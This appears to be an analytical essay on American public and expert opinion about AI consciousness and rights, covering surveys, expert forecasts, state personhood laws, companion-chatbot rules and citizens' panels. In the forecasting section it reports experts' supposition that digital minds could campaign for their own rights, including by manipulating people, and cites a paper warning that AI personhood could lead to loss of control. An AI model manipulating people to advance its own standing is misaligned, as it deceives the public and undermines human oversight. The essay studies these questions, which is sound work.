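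Anthis and colleagues found that support for legal rights for sentient AI was 37% in the Sentience Institute's 2021 survey and 38% in 2023. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that it fell to 31% in 2026. The drop since 2021 is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 69% in 2026.

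Division can increase when support for a statement falls. If a share p of people agree with the statement and the rest disagree, the chance that two random people take opposite sides is 2p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half.

| Statement about sentient AI | Agreed, 2021 | Agreed, 2026 | Chance that two people disagree, 2021 | Chance that two people disagree, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
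| It deserves respect | 75% | 64% | 38% | 46% |
| Welfare standards should protect it | 59% | 51% | 48% | 50% |
| It should have legal rights | 37% | 31% | 47% | 43% |

Americans have become less sympathetic towards AI on questions of respect, welfare and legal rights. They are now closer to evenly split on respect and welfare, but more united against legal rights. These percentages count mild and strong agreement alike, so people may be evenly split without feeling strongly.

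Experts are divided too. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The median researcher put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. Answers for 2100 varied more within each group than between the groups, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points in both.

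The public and researchers differed more about policy. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, while among researchers 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Only 31% of the public favoured an outright government ban and 41% opposed one, whereas 66% backed a ban on sentient AI in the AIMS survey six months later. Part of the gap arises because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, while Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer. But even among those who took a side in the Dreksler survey, only 43% favoured a ban. Since opinion changes this much with the question, probably not many people would fight for a ban.

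They also found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. This finding may matter more as AI improves. When an AI does one of these jobs well, people who hold the common view must decide either that it has subjective experience or that the job never required it, and they may disagree about which.

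People who work with AI disagree with one another about these questions. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the public with practitioners in AI and language technology, and about half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI can or will think or be conscious. Among practitioners, 42% strongly rejected the idea that AI would ever need protections like human rights, 17% rejected it more weakly and 21% were neutral. The remaining fifth or so gave other answers, including some who thought it would.

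### Scepticism about machines that seem human

Future AI might be much more convincing than a chatbot. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Caviola and Ali Ladak, one of the AIMS researchers, studied whether that would change people's minds. Across five experiments, 3,455 participants imagined meeting AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, they attributed about as much consciousness to the most advanced AI as to an ant, and far less than to a chimpanzee.

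People rated a system as more conscious when they had formed an emotional connection with it, when experts vouched for its consciousness, when it had a body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest effect came from a story in which a person gradually turned into an AI and kept their memories. Ratings of the more advanced systems also varied widely, with many very low and others very high.

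That spread supports Caviola's prediction better than the averages do, because there would be no second camp if everyone rated the machines like ants. But participants only imagined these machines, and reading about an emotional connection is a poor substitute for years of conversation. The sample may also matter. Pauketat and colleagues list research on digital sentience scepticism among the work that uses Prolific. In their own comparison, 64% of Prolific users denied that sentient AI existed, against 45% of the more representative sample.

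People may also be kinder to AI than their beliefs suggest. PRISM's page for an interview with Lucius Caviola mentions economic games in which people refused to harm an AI even though they said it was not conscious. They may have disliked the act itself, as many people would dislike kicking a toy dog. A campaign against cruelty to AI could therefore win supporters who do not believe anything is being hurt.

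### What experts forecast

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. About 50 of them answered the questions about society, for which they had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and describe the world ten years after its creation.

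| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who want basic protection from harm for them | 50% |
| Share who want civil rights for them as well | 30% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds consistently demand legal protection | 80% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

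The first two rows describe an almost evenly split public, but the last puts the chance of a major political fight below 50%. The experts disagreed widely about how likely that fight is, with the middle half of their answers spanning 59 percentage points.

Those who expected conflict over AI consciousness said that digital minds could campaign for themselves, openly or by manipulation, and that both sides would have intuitively appealing arguments. Others thought voters would put human problems first, or companies would train their systems not to ask for rights. Wars, job losses and long-running disputes would also compete for attention.

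The 37.5% applies only if digital minds arrive by 2040, which the median expert thought 40% likely. Multiplying the two gives

0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15

so these experts' answers imply something like a 15% chance of a major US political fight over real digital minds by about 2050. That leaves out fights over systems that merely seem conscious, which would not have to wait for a real digital mind.

All these numbers are uncertain. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible and important. Forecasters have also misjudged public opinion on this subject before. Users of the prediction site Metaculus expected about 15% of Americans to support legal rights for sentient AI in 2021, but the Sentience Institute found that 37% did. They expected 24% to support a ban on developing sentient AI, but 58% did. They underestimated support for both policies,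 perhaps because they assumed most people would have no view.

### Slavery, abortion and animals

Caviola compares a conflict over AI rights with several past conflicts, the worst of which was the American Civil War. He considers a civil war over AI very unlikely, but finds some of the parallels disturbing. People's views on slavery correlated with their region, party and wealth. Abolition cost slaveholders much of their fortune and, in some states, turned an all-white electorate into one with a Black majority. Freeing AIs could likewise deprive owners of property and shift political power.

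The parallel has limits. Slaveholders were concentrated in one part of the country, where they controlled governments that could raise armies, but people all over the United States use the same AI systems. Enslaved people also described their own suffering, and many escaped, rebelled or fought for the Union, so nobody needed a theory of consciousness to know that they suffered. A chatbot's claim to suffer is much weaker evidence of suffering.

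Abortion is a closer comparison in one respect, because people disagree about when a being starts to matter and no experiment can settle the question. The dispute has divided Americans for half a century and led a few extremists to murder doctors, but it has not destabilised the country. Caviola thinks convictions about AI could be stronger, since the issue may feel less abstract to people who live with an AI companion. A moral question can also take a long time to become partisan. In the early 1970s, ordinary Democrats and Republicans held similar views on abortion, and they moved apart only after their politicians had.

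Animals are the most useful comparison, because people have long had to judge minds unlike their own while having an economic interest in the answer. Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) use this comparison in *What will society think about AI consciousness?* to identify psychological, social and economic influences on how people will see AI. Farming shows the economic influence, since people who eat meat have a reason not to think too hard about what pigs feel. Most Americans still eat meat despite support for a slaughterhouse ban, and the animal rights movement remains small. If AI follows this pattern, people will express sympathy but change little, and they will seldom fight over it. Society would stay peaceful, but any AI that could suffer would continue to do so.

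AI differs from animals in ways that could make conflict more likely. It can argue its own case in fluent English to millions of people at once. But people are also more likely to fear that AI will take over than that animals will, and this fear could make them oppose protecting it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Convincing people that a system is conscious may therefore make some of them want to protect it and others want to destroy it.

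### Whether people will care enough

Most people may never care enough about AI consciousness to fight over it. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and presumably even fewer rank AI consciousness among them. Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for protecting AI with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment, and the level was closer to support for protecting businesses. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, name "quiescence" alongside conflict as a bad outcome of moral disagreement. People might stop contesting the issue and leave companies to do as they like.

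Conflict is possible even if most people are indifferent, because movements begin with small minorities. If 17% of the roughly 270 million American adults believe that sentient AI exists, that is about 46 million people. If one in a thousand of them became an activist, there would be 46,000, enough to picket offices and file lawsuits. But a conflict would also require opponents who feel threatened by them. Few politicians currently have reason to feel threatened, because the people who want rights for AI are poorly organised and have no powerful bloc of voters behind them.

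### Signs of conflict in 2025 and 2026

Three developments would suggest that disagreement was turning into conflict: the political parties taking opposite sides, organised movements forming on both sides, and people feeling more strongly about the issue.

The political parties show little sign yet of dividing over AI consciousness. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve states with bills to rule out rights for AI since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient". According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. That margin is too wide for a vote split along party lines.

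Sponsors of bills to deny AI legal personhood come from both parties. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma Republican, as saying that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would". He also mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a similar bill from Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, who also wants to stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Someone could support her bill for that reason and still believe that AI has feelings.

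Legislatures can repeal laws that declare AI nonsentient, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that these laws settle the question permanently. Such a law also gives future campaigners something definite to oppose, which they lack today.

Ordinary Americans do show a modest ideological difference. It can be estimated from the AIMS comparison of two samples in 2024. The Ipsos sample was 0.31 points more conservative on a five-point scale and scored 0.19 points higher on support for treating sentient AI well. Pauketat and colleagues calculated that politics alone contributed −26.8% of that gap, so each step towards "very conservative" went with a change in support of about

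(−0.268 × 0.19) / 0.31 ≈ −0.16 points

Over the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", this adds up to about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Politicians could exploit a difference of that size, but it is unclear which party would defend digital minds. Liberals have also become more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity. One of Caviola and Saad's experts suggested that the left might hesitate to defend digital minds because it distrusts the technology industry.

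Organisations concerned with AI welfare are growing, but they consist mainly of researchers. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that Anthropic hired a welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, and that philanthropic funders began to take the subject seriously. Two new groups, Reciprocal Research and Caviola's own Cambridge Digital Minds, study consciousness and its social effects. None of this is a mass movement. The closest thing to one may be the conference in Berkeley that Gault describes, where language models joined the discussion through loudspeakers.

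Opponents have started to organise as well. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for today's most advanced AI would be "both unjustified and disastrous", partly because it could lead to a loss of control. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Caviola had predicted that safety campaigners might oppose AI rights if they saw a trade-off with human safety, and this paper is an early example. But other people concerned with safety see common ground. On average, Caviola and Saad's experts leaned slightly towards expecting the two causes to help each other rather than clash.

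There is little evidence on how strongly people feel about AI consciousness. On the AIMS index of willingness to campaign for sentient AI, Americans averaged 3.81 in 2024, just below the midpoint of 4. The subject has reached political commentary. Days after Anthropic announced its ban on extreme cruelty towards its models, McCarthy replied in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* that nobody can be cruel to a toaster. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care for AI and those who flatly oppose it. So far, the attacks on AI companies and data centres have been about extinction, surveillance or the use of land and power, and none of the known attackers said they were acting on behalf of AI.

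All these measures concern attitudes to AI, but in this conflict people would be hostile to each other. Pollsters already measure such hostility between Democrats and Republicans by asking how they would feel if their child married someone from the other party. They could ask the same about someone who campaigns for AI rights, or someone who mocks those who do. If people became more unhappy about such marriages from year to year, that would be better evidence of a coming conflict than any change in the number of people who think a chatbot can feel.

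## Whether research on attitudes can improve the governance of human-like AI

Measuring hostility more accurately can help prevent it only if the findings lead to laws or products that work. For the findings to make conflict less likely through politics, fear has to affect which policies people support, and their support has to affect what governments do. Researchers can also bring their findings directly to legislators and companies.

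### Fear and support for regulation

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 AIMS supplement to test whether fear and trust predict support for regulating AI. Their measure of perceived risk combined the three AIMS statements about harm with a statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction. They separated mild regulation, which would slow AI development, from strong regulation, which would ban sentient AI, AI smarter than humans, and data centres large enough to train it.

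The figures below come from a regression that controls for the other measures and for characteristics such as age, income and politics. A figure of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on that row's measure support the policy half a standard deviation more, on average.

| | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
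| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. Each extra point on its 7-point scale was associated with about 0.6 points more support for bans and 0.5 points more for slowing down. Personal characteristics and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the differences in support. Adding trust raised the share explained to 20% to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

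In the raw data from Bullock and colleagues, trust in government is almost unrelated to support for regulating AI, with correlations of −0.05 for slowing down and −0.01 for bans. They conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI itself. People who trust the government also tend to trust the companies and AI, which goes with less support for regulation, and the two tendencies roughly cancel out. A government that became more trusted might therefore gain no support for regulation if people came to trust the companies more as well. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person could believe without trusting them to do it well.

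Support averaged 4.79 out of 7 for policies to slow AI down and 4.71 for bans, and respondents who favoured one usually favoured the other. A legislator could learn from this that people want AI restrained, but not which kind of policy they prefer.

The link between perceived risk and support for regulation may also be weaker than it looks. Agreement bias could create part of it, since agreeing with statements raised scores on both the risk measure and the ban measure. The measure of support for slowing down includes one statement that supporters have to reject, and its link with risk is weaker, though the policies also differ. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes. Experiments that raised perceived threat did not reliably raise support for bans, but in one that Bullock and colleagues cite, by Heinrich and Witko (2024), presenting automation as a threat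 to jobs increased support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology.

### Public opinion and policy

Political scientists have studied for decades whether governments do what the public wants, and their answers conflict. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) identified 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy changed around the same time. In about a third of cases, it did not. When policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large and the issue prominent.

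Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a bleaker conclusion from 1,779 policy proposals made between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of wealthy Americans and organised interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no separate influence on which proposals the government adopted. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Both papers' findings are consistent with average citizens often getting what they want only because richer people want it too.

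State legislatures matter most here because they have passed most of the American rules on human-like AI. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies across the states and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

Two experiments tested more directly whether politicians will act on surveys they are given, as attitude researchers hope. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online tool showing what their constituents thought. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents'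 opinions. So a well-timed survey on a single vote can influence legislators, but most will not seek one out.

Public opinion on AI consciousness is unlikely to have much influence on policy for now. Page and Shapiro found that policy matched public opinion most closely on prominent issues, and few voters rank even AI in general among their main concerns. Legislators therefore risk little at the next election by ignoring what people think about conscious machines. This means that people with strong views and the time to draft a bill can have more influence.

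### Rules on human-like AI

Governments and companies have already begun to make rules for AI that seems to have a mind.

| Rule | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on AI personhood | AI cannot be a legal person | Enacted in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if users could be misled | In force since January 2026 |
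| New York's companion chatbot law | Bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 | Signed in October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | Providers must assess safety and are liable if they break the rules | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Users may not engage in sustained, needless cruelty towards its models | In force since 12 November 2026 |

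The personhood laws agree with public opinion about AI, since only 31% of Americans support legal rights for sentient AI, but that opinion does not seem to have produced them. Idaho's statute, quoted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood in a single sentence to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. The Regulatory Review traces Washington State's bill to a vote in the city of Everett that gave a river legal rights. The legislator who introduced the bill was objecting to what he called an anti-development agenda, and his bill excludes AI from legal status along with the weather and astronomical objects. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all used the same list of 11 excluded categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law, which suggests they were not responding to local opinion about AI.

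Ohio's bill is more directly about AI. Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, gave a religious reason for it, that only humans are made in the image of God, and a legal one. He wants courts to hold a person responsible for harm rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill would also stop AI systems from marrying and from holding decision-making roles in companies. The hearing records in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* list a witness from the Alliance for Secure AI among the bill's supporters, so it appeals to some people who worry about AI safety as well as to religious conservatives.

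These bills have had mixed success. Tennessee's passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that the governor signed it. Oklahoma's passed the House easily but does not appear to have become law. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of the state's AI bills stalled this year. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio's legislators had little chance of passing any AI rules before their December deadline. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's existing law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June.

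The rules on companion chatbots have a different origin. Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's Senate Bill 243, campaigned for it with the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The bill also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California added a law requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to an independent audit. New York's law also protects children, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks it.

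China's measures cover "anthropomorphic" AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies adopted them on 10 April 2026, less than three months after a public consultation closed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that they must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the rights of individuals among the official aims. *China's new AI rules*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes concern about emotional dependence,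 manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people.

In both countries, the rules on companions respond mainly to people becoming too fond of chatbots, which is nearly the opposite of fearing them. These legislators and officials did not cite surveys or experiments on perceived threat among their reasons, but they may still have been responding to the public mood. Levy notes that New York's governor signed the law during her re-election campaign, at a time of growing warnings about AI.

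Anthropic's ban also had little to do with attitude research. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company revises the policy each year in response to what its models can do and to customer feedback. Customers who write to a company may have unusually strong opinions and are no substitute for a representative sample. The ban builds on a feature from August 2025 that lets Claude end some abusive conversations. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation at the time that it was highly uncertain about Claude's moral status and wanted to reduce possible harm in ways that took few resources. Its evidence came from tests in which an earlier model showed apparent distress and tended to leave harmful conversations when it could.

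The ban covers only repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (CBS News, 2026) lists ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research among the behavior it does not cover. Claude's ability to end a conversation remains the main means of enforcement. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. Although the rule is modest, commentators ridiculed it and Suleyman attacked it. A vignette experiment could have estimated beforehand how the public would react and whether a different justification would provoke less hostility.

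Public anger can prompt a company to act faster than a survey can. In late September, according to SmarterArticles, a software project called the AI Torture Chamber spread widely online. Its maker had altered the internal activity of freely available language models until they produced sentences such as "I feel like I'm drowning". People urged one another to report the project to GitHub, which hosted the code. Accounts of what followed differ, but *The Independent* reported within days that GitHub had left the project up and added a warning. GitHub was reacting to complaints from people who may have been a small and unusual minority. A survey could have shown whether most people agreed with them.

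### Product design and public information

Designers can use attitude research without waiting for new laws. The experiments described earlier suggest that a company worried about fear should look first at how independently its system acts. Research could be more useful for testing the remedies that laws already require. For example, California's three-hour reminder is based on the assumption that telling young people a chatbot is not human will protect them, but a teenager who knows that her companion is software may still feel that it understands her.

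The effects of a reminder are easy to test before it becomes compulsory. A company could show it to a random half of adult volunteers for a month, then compare the two halves' beliefs about the chatbot, their attachment to it and how they treat people who disagree with them about it. If, for example, the reminder reduced the share who thought the chatbot had feelings from 20% to 15% but left attachment unchanged, it would have corrected a few people's beliefs without reducing the dependence that worried the lawmakers. A regulator could ask for such results as part of the safety assessments and audits that China and California already require.

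Public preferences can also shape a model's behaviour directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support. This model performed about as well as a standard model and showed less social bias. A company could use the same process to ask whether a chatbot should say it is lonely, or how it should answer someone who asks whether it is conscious. The vote would show what people want from a chatbot but could not establish whether it has feelings.

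Research on attitudes can also guide public information campaigns. The reading experiments suggest that a campaign should focus on what AI systems can do rather than on the words used to describe them. An honest campaign would have to include some of the dangers, so it would not always be reassuring. Encouraging people to use AI might also reduce fear, though the evidence that contact reduces fear comes from studies of human groups.

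The most promising approach may be to tell people what others really think. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side supported political violence several times more than it did. Telling participants the real figures reduced their own support for violence by about a third. If camps form over AI rights, each may also come to believe the worst of the other. People who want to protect chatbots may think that sceptics enjoy cruelty, and sceptics may think that the other side wants chatbots to vote. Publishing accurate survey results could correct both impressions cheaply. However, Mernyk and colleagues measured what people said about violence rather than what they did, and nobody knows how well the method would work in a dispute that has hardly begun.

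### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on consciousness

Bales and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, argue that if people go on disagreeing about whether AI is conscious, continuing public deliberation should be central to how a society handles this. By discussing the matter, people may find policies they can all accept, or work out a bargain, even if nobody changes their mind about consciousness.

People can support the same policy for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A law against tormenting chatbots could win this kind of support. If 30 people in a group of 100 think that chatbots might suffer, another 30 think that chatbots feel nothing but that practising cruelty makes people crueller, and the other 40 see no reason for a law, then 60 support it although only 30 believe that it might protect chatbots from suffering. There is some evidence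 that people would reason this way, since participants in the economic games mentioned earlier refused to harm an AI that they said was not conscious.

In a compromise, by contrast, each side gives up something it wants. People who believe AI can suffer might get minimum standards for its treatment and in return accept that it cannot own property or vote. The Regulatory Review's proposals for the personhood laws would work similarly. The article suggests that such a law should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review. Supporters would get their ban on AI personhood now, but opponents would be guaranteed a chance to reopen the question. The article cites the United Kingdom's standing committee, which advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops.

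The same article gives a reason for such a review. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using certain funds to advocate gun control. The restriction did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for more than two decades. A law declaring AI "nonsentient" might likewise discourage officials from funding research on AI consciousness, though the state laws do not address research budgets and most funding comes from other sources.

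Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation is slow and difficult to sustain, and they think it depends on mutual respect and "democratic hope". Consensus is also much harder to reach when the dispute is over something valuable than when a policy requires little sacrifice, as with a rule against pointless cruelty. No wording will satisfy both a company that owns a million AI workers and an activist who wants to free them. If AI systems are conscious, the parties with the most at stake would also have no say, and humans could agree on a policy that was terrible for the AI.

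An overlapping consensus can also form without much deliberation, and the personhood bills are close to an example. Like the people in the imaginary meeting, the bills' supporters agree on a policy for different reasons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* finds that they want variously to honour religious beliefs, keep humans accountable for harm and protect children. It also reports almost no organised opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. Deliberation should add a serious hearing for the objections.

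Citizens' panels are the best-tested way to do this. Organisers choose people by lottery to resemble the population, give them time to question experts, and ask for recommendations. In 2019 about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) report that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and felt more warmly towards each other, while a comparison group changed much less. In Ireland, a similar assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban the following year. Irish opinion had been changing for decades, so the assembly may have mostly revealed a majority that already existed.

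Citizens' panels on AI have mostly dealt with its uses. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. For medical decisions they preferred accuracy, while in recruitment and criminal justice they gave explanations at least as much weight. These judgments are more helpful to a regulator than a poll in which most people say they want both. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch proposes citizens' panels on sentience, including in AI. Experts would say which beings might realistically be sentient, and citizens would judge which precautions were proportionate. Birch sensibly does not ask citizens to settle the science, but such panels are largely untried for AI.

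Surveys could help such panels by showing where people are likely to agree. Most polls ask whether people believe in AI consciousness or support rights for AI, the questions on which they are least likely to agree. A more useful poll would list specific rules and ask respondents which ones they would accept and why. A rule that believers and sceptics both accept is a good candidate for legislation, and their reasons would show whether the agreement was likely to last. For example, support based on the belief that chatbots feel nothing could disappear if that belief changed.

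### Dangers of using attitude research

Reducing fear could do harm if the fear is justified, because politicians may need public pressure to act against a powerful industry. If the link found by Bullock and colleagues were causal, a campaign that lowered perceived risk by half a point would lower support for bans by about

0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3 points

on a 7-point scale. For anyone who shares Christiano's estimate of the danger, that is a reason to leave the fear alone.

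Those who favour attitude research can reply that the experiments found no reliable effect of threat on support for bans, so calming people may do no harm. But they cannot also claim that studying fear will improve policy through public support, because that claim requires fear to affect which policies people support. If fear does have this effect, reducing it can weaken a justified restriction.

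Researchers can aim to reduce hostility without trying to reduce concern, since almost nobody who fears AI is violent. Giving frightened people a lawful way to affect decisions, such as a vote on a local data centre, might make violence less attractive without telling them that there is nothing to fear. An organisation that only tries to lower fear is doing public relations, so researchers could also commit in advance to publishing findings that people are too relaxed about some danger.

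Manipulation is a more immediate danger, because anyone who wants to influence people can use research on what influences them. A company that sells AI companions could use the research on which features make an AI seem conscious to add all of them to its products. A company that feared regulation could spend its money on seeming trustworthy, since people who trust AI companies are less keen on slowing development. Campaigners for AI rights could use the story of a person who gradually turns into a machine, which raised attributions of consciousness more than anything else Caviola and Ladak tried. Politicians already use research this way. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that American leaders often use polls to find the words that will win support for a policy they have already chosen.

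The usual defence is that large companies can learn all this anyway. They can test two versions of a chatbot on millions of users and keep the one that people return to more often, and they do not have to publish the results. Public research gives regulators and journalists some of the same knowledge, and a regulator who knows that a feature exploits lonely users can forbid it. This defence is persuasive when applied to large companies, but less so when applied to small firms and political campaigns, which could not afford to run the experiments themselves. Researchers can limit the damage by studying how people resist persuasion as well as how it works, and by not optimising messages for one side.

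Polls can also make a problem easier to neglect, as the 2024 series warned, because few politicians will work on an issue when a survey shows that voters do not care about it. This neglect would do the most harm if AI could suffer, since AIs could not vote and, on current evidence, few people would support them.

Politicians without polls still form impressions of what voters want, and these are often wrong. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that American politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A politician without data on AI might rely on whoever complained most recently, as GitHub may have done. Pollsters can check whether indifferent respondents have thought about the question by asking how much they have heard about it and how easily they would change their minds. A citizens' panel can show what people think after hearing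 the evidence. If panel members were still indifferent after several days of argument, that would be a more serious finding than a quick "no opinion", though it could not show that a machine feels nothing.
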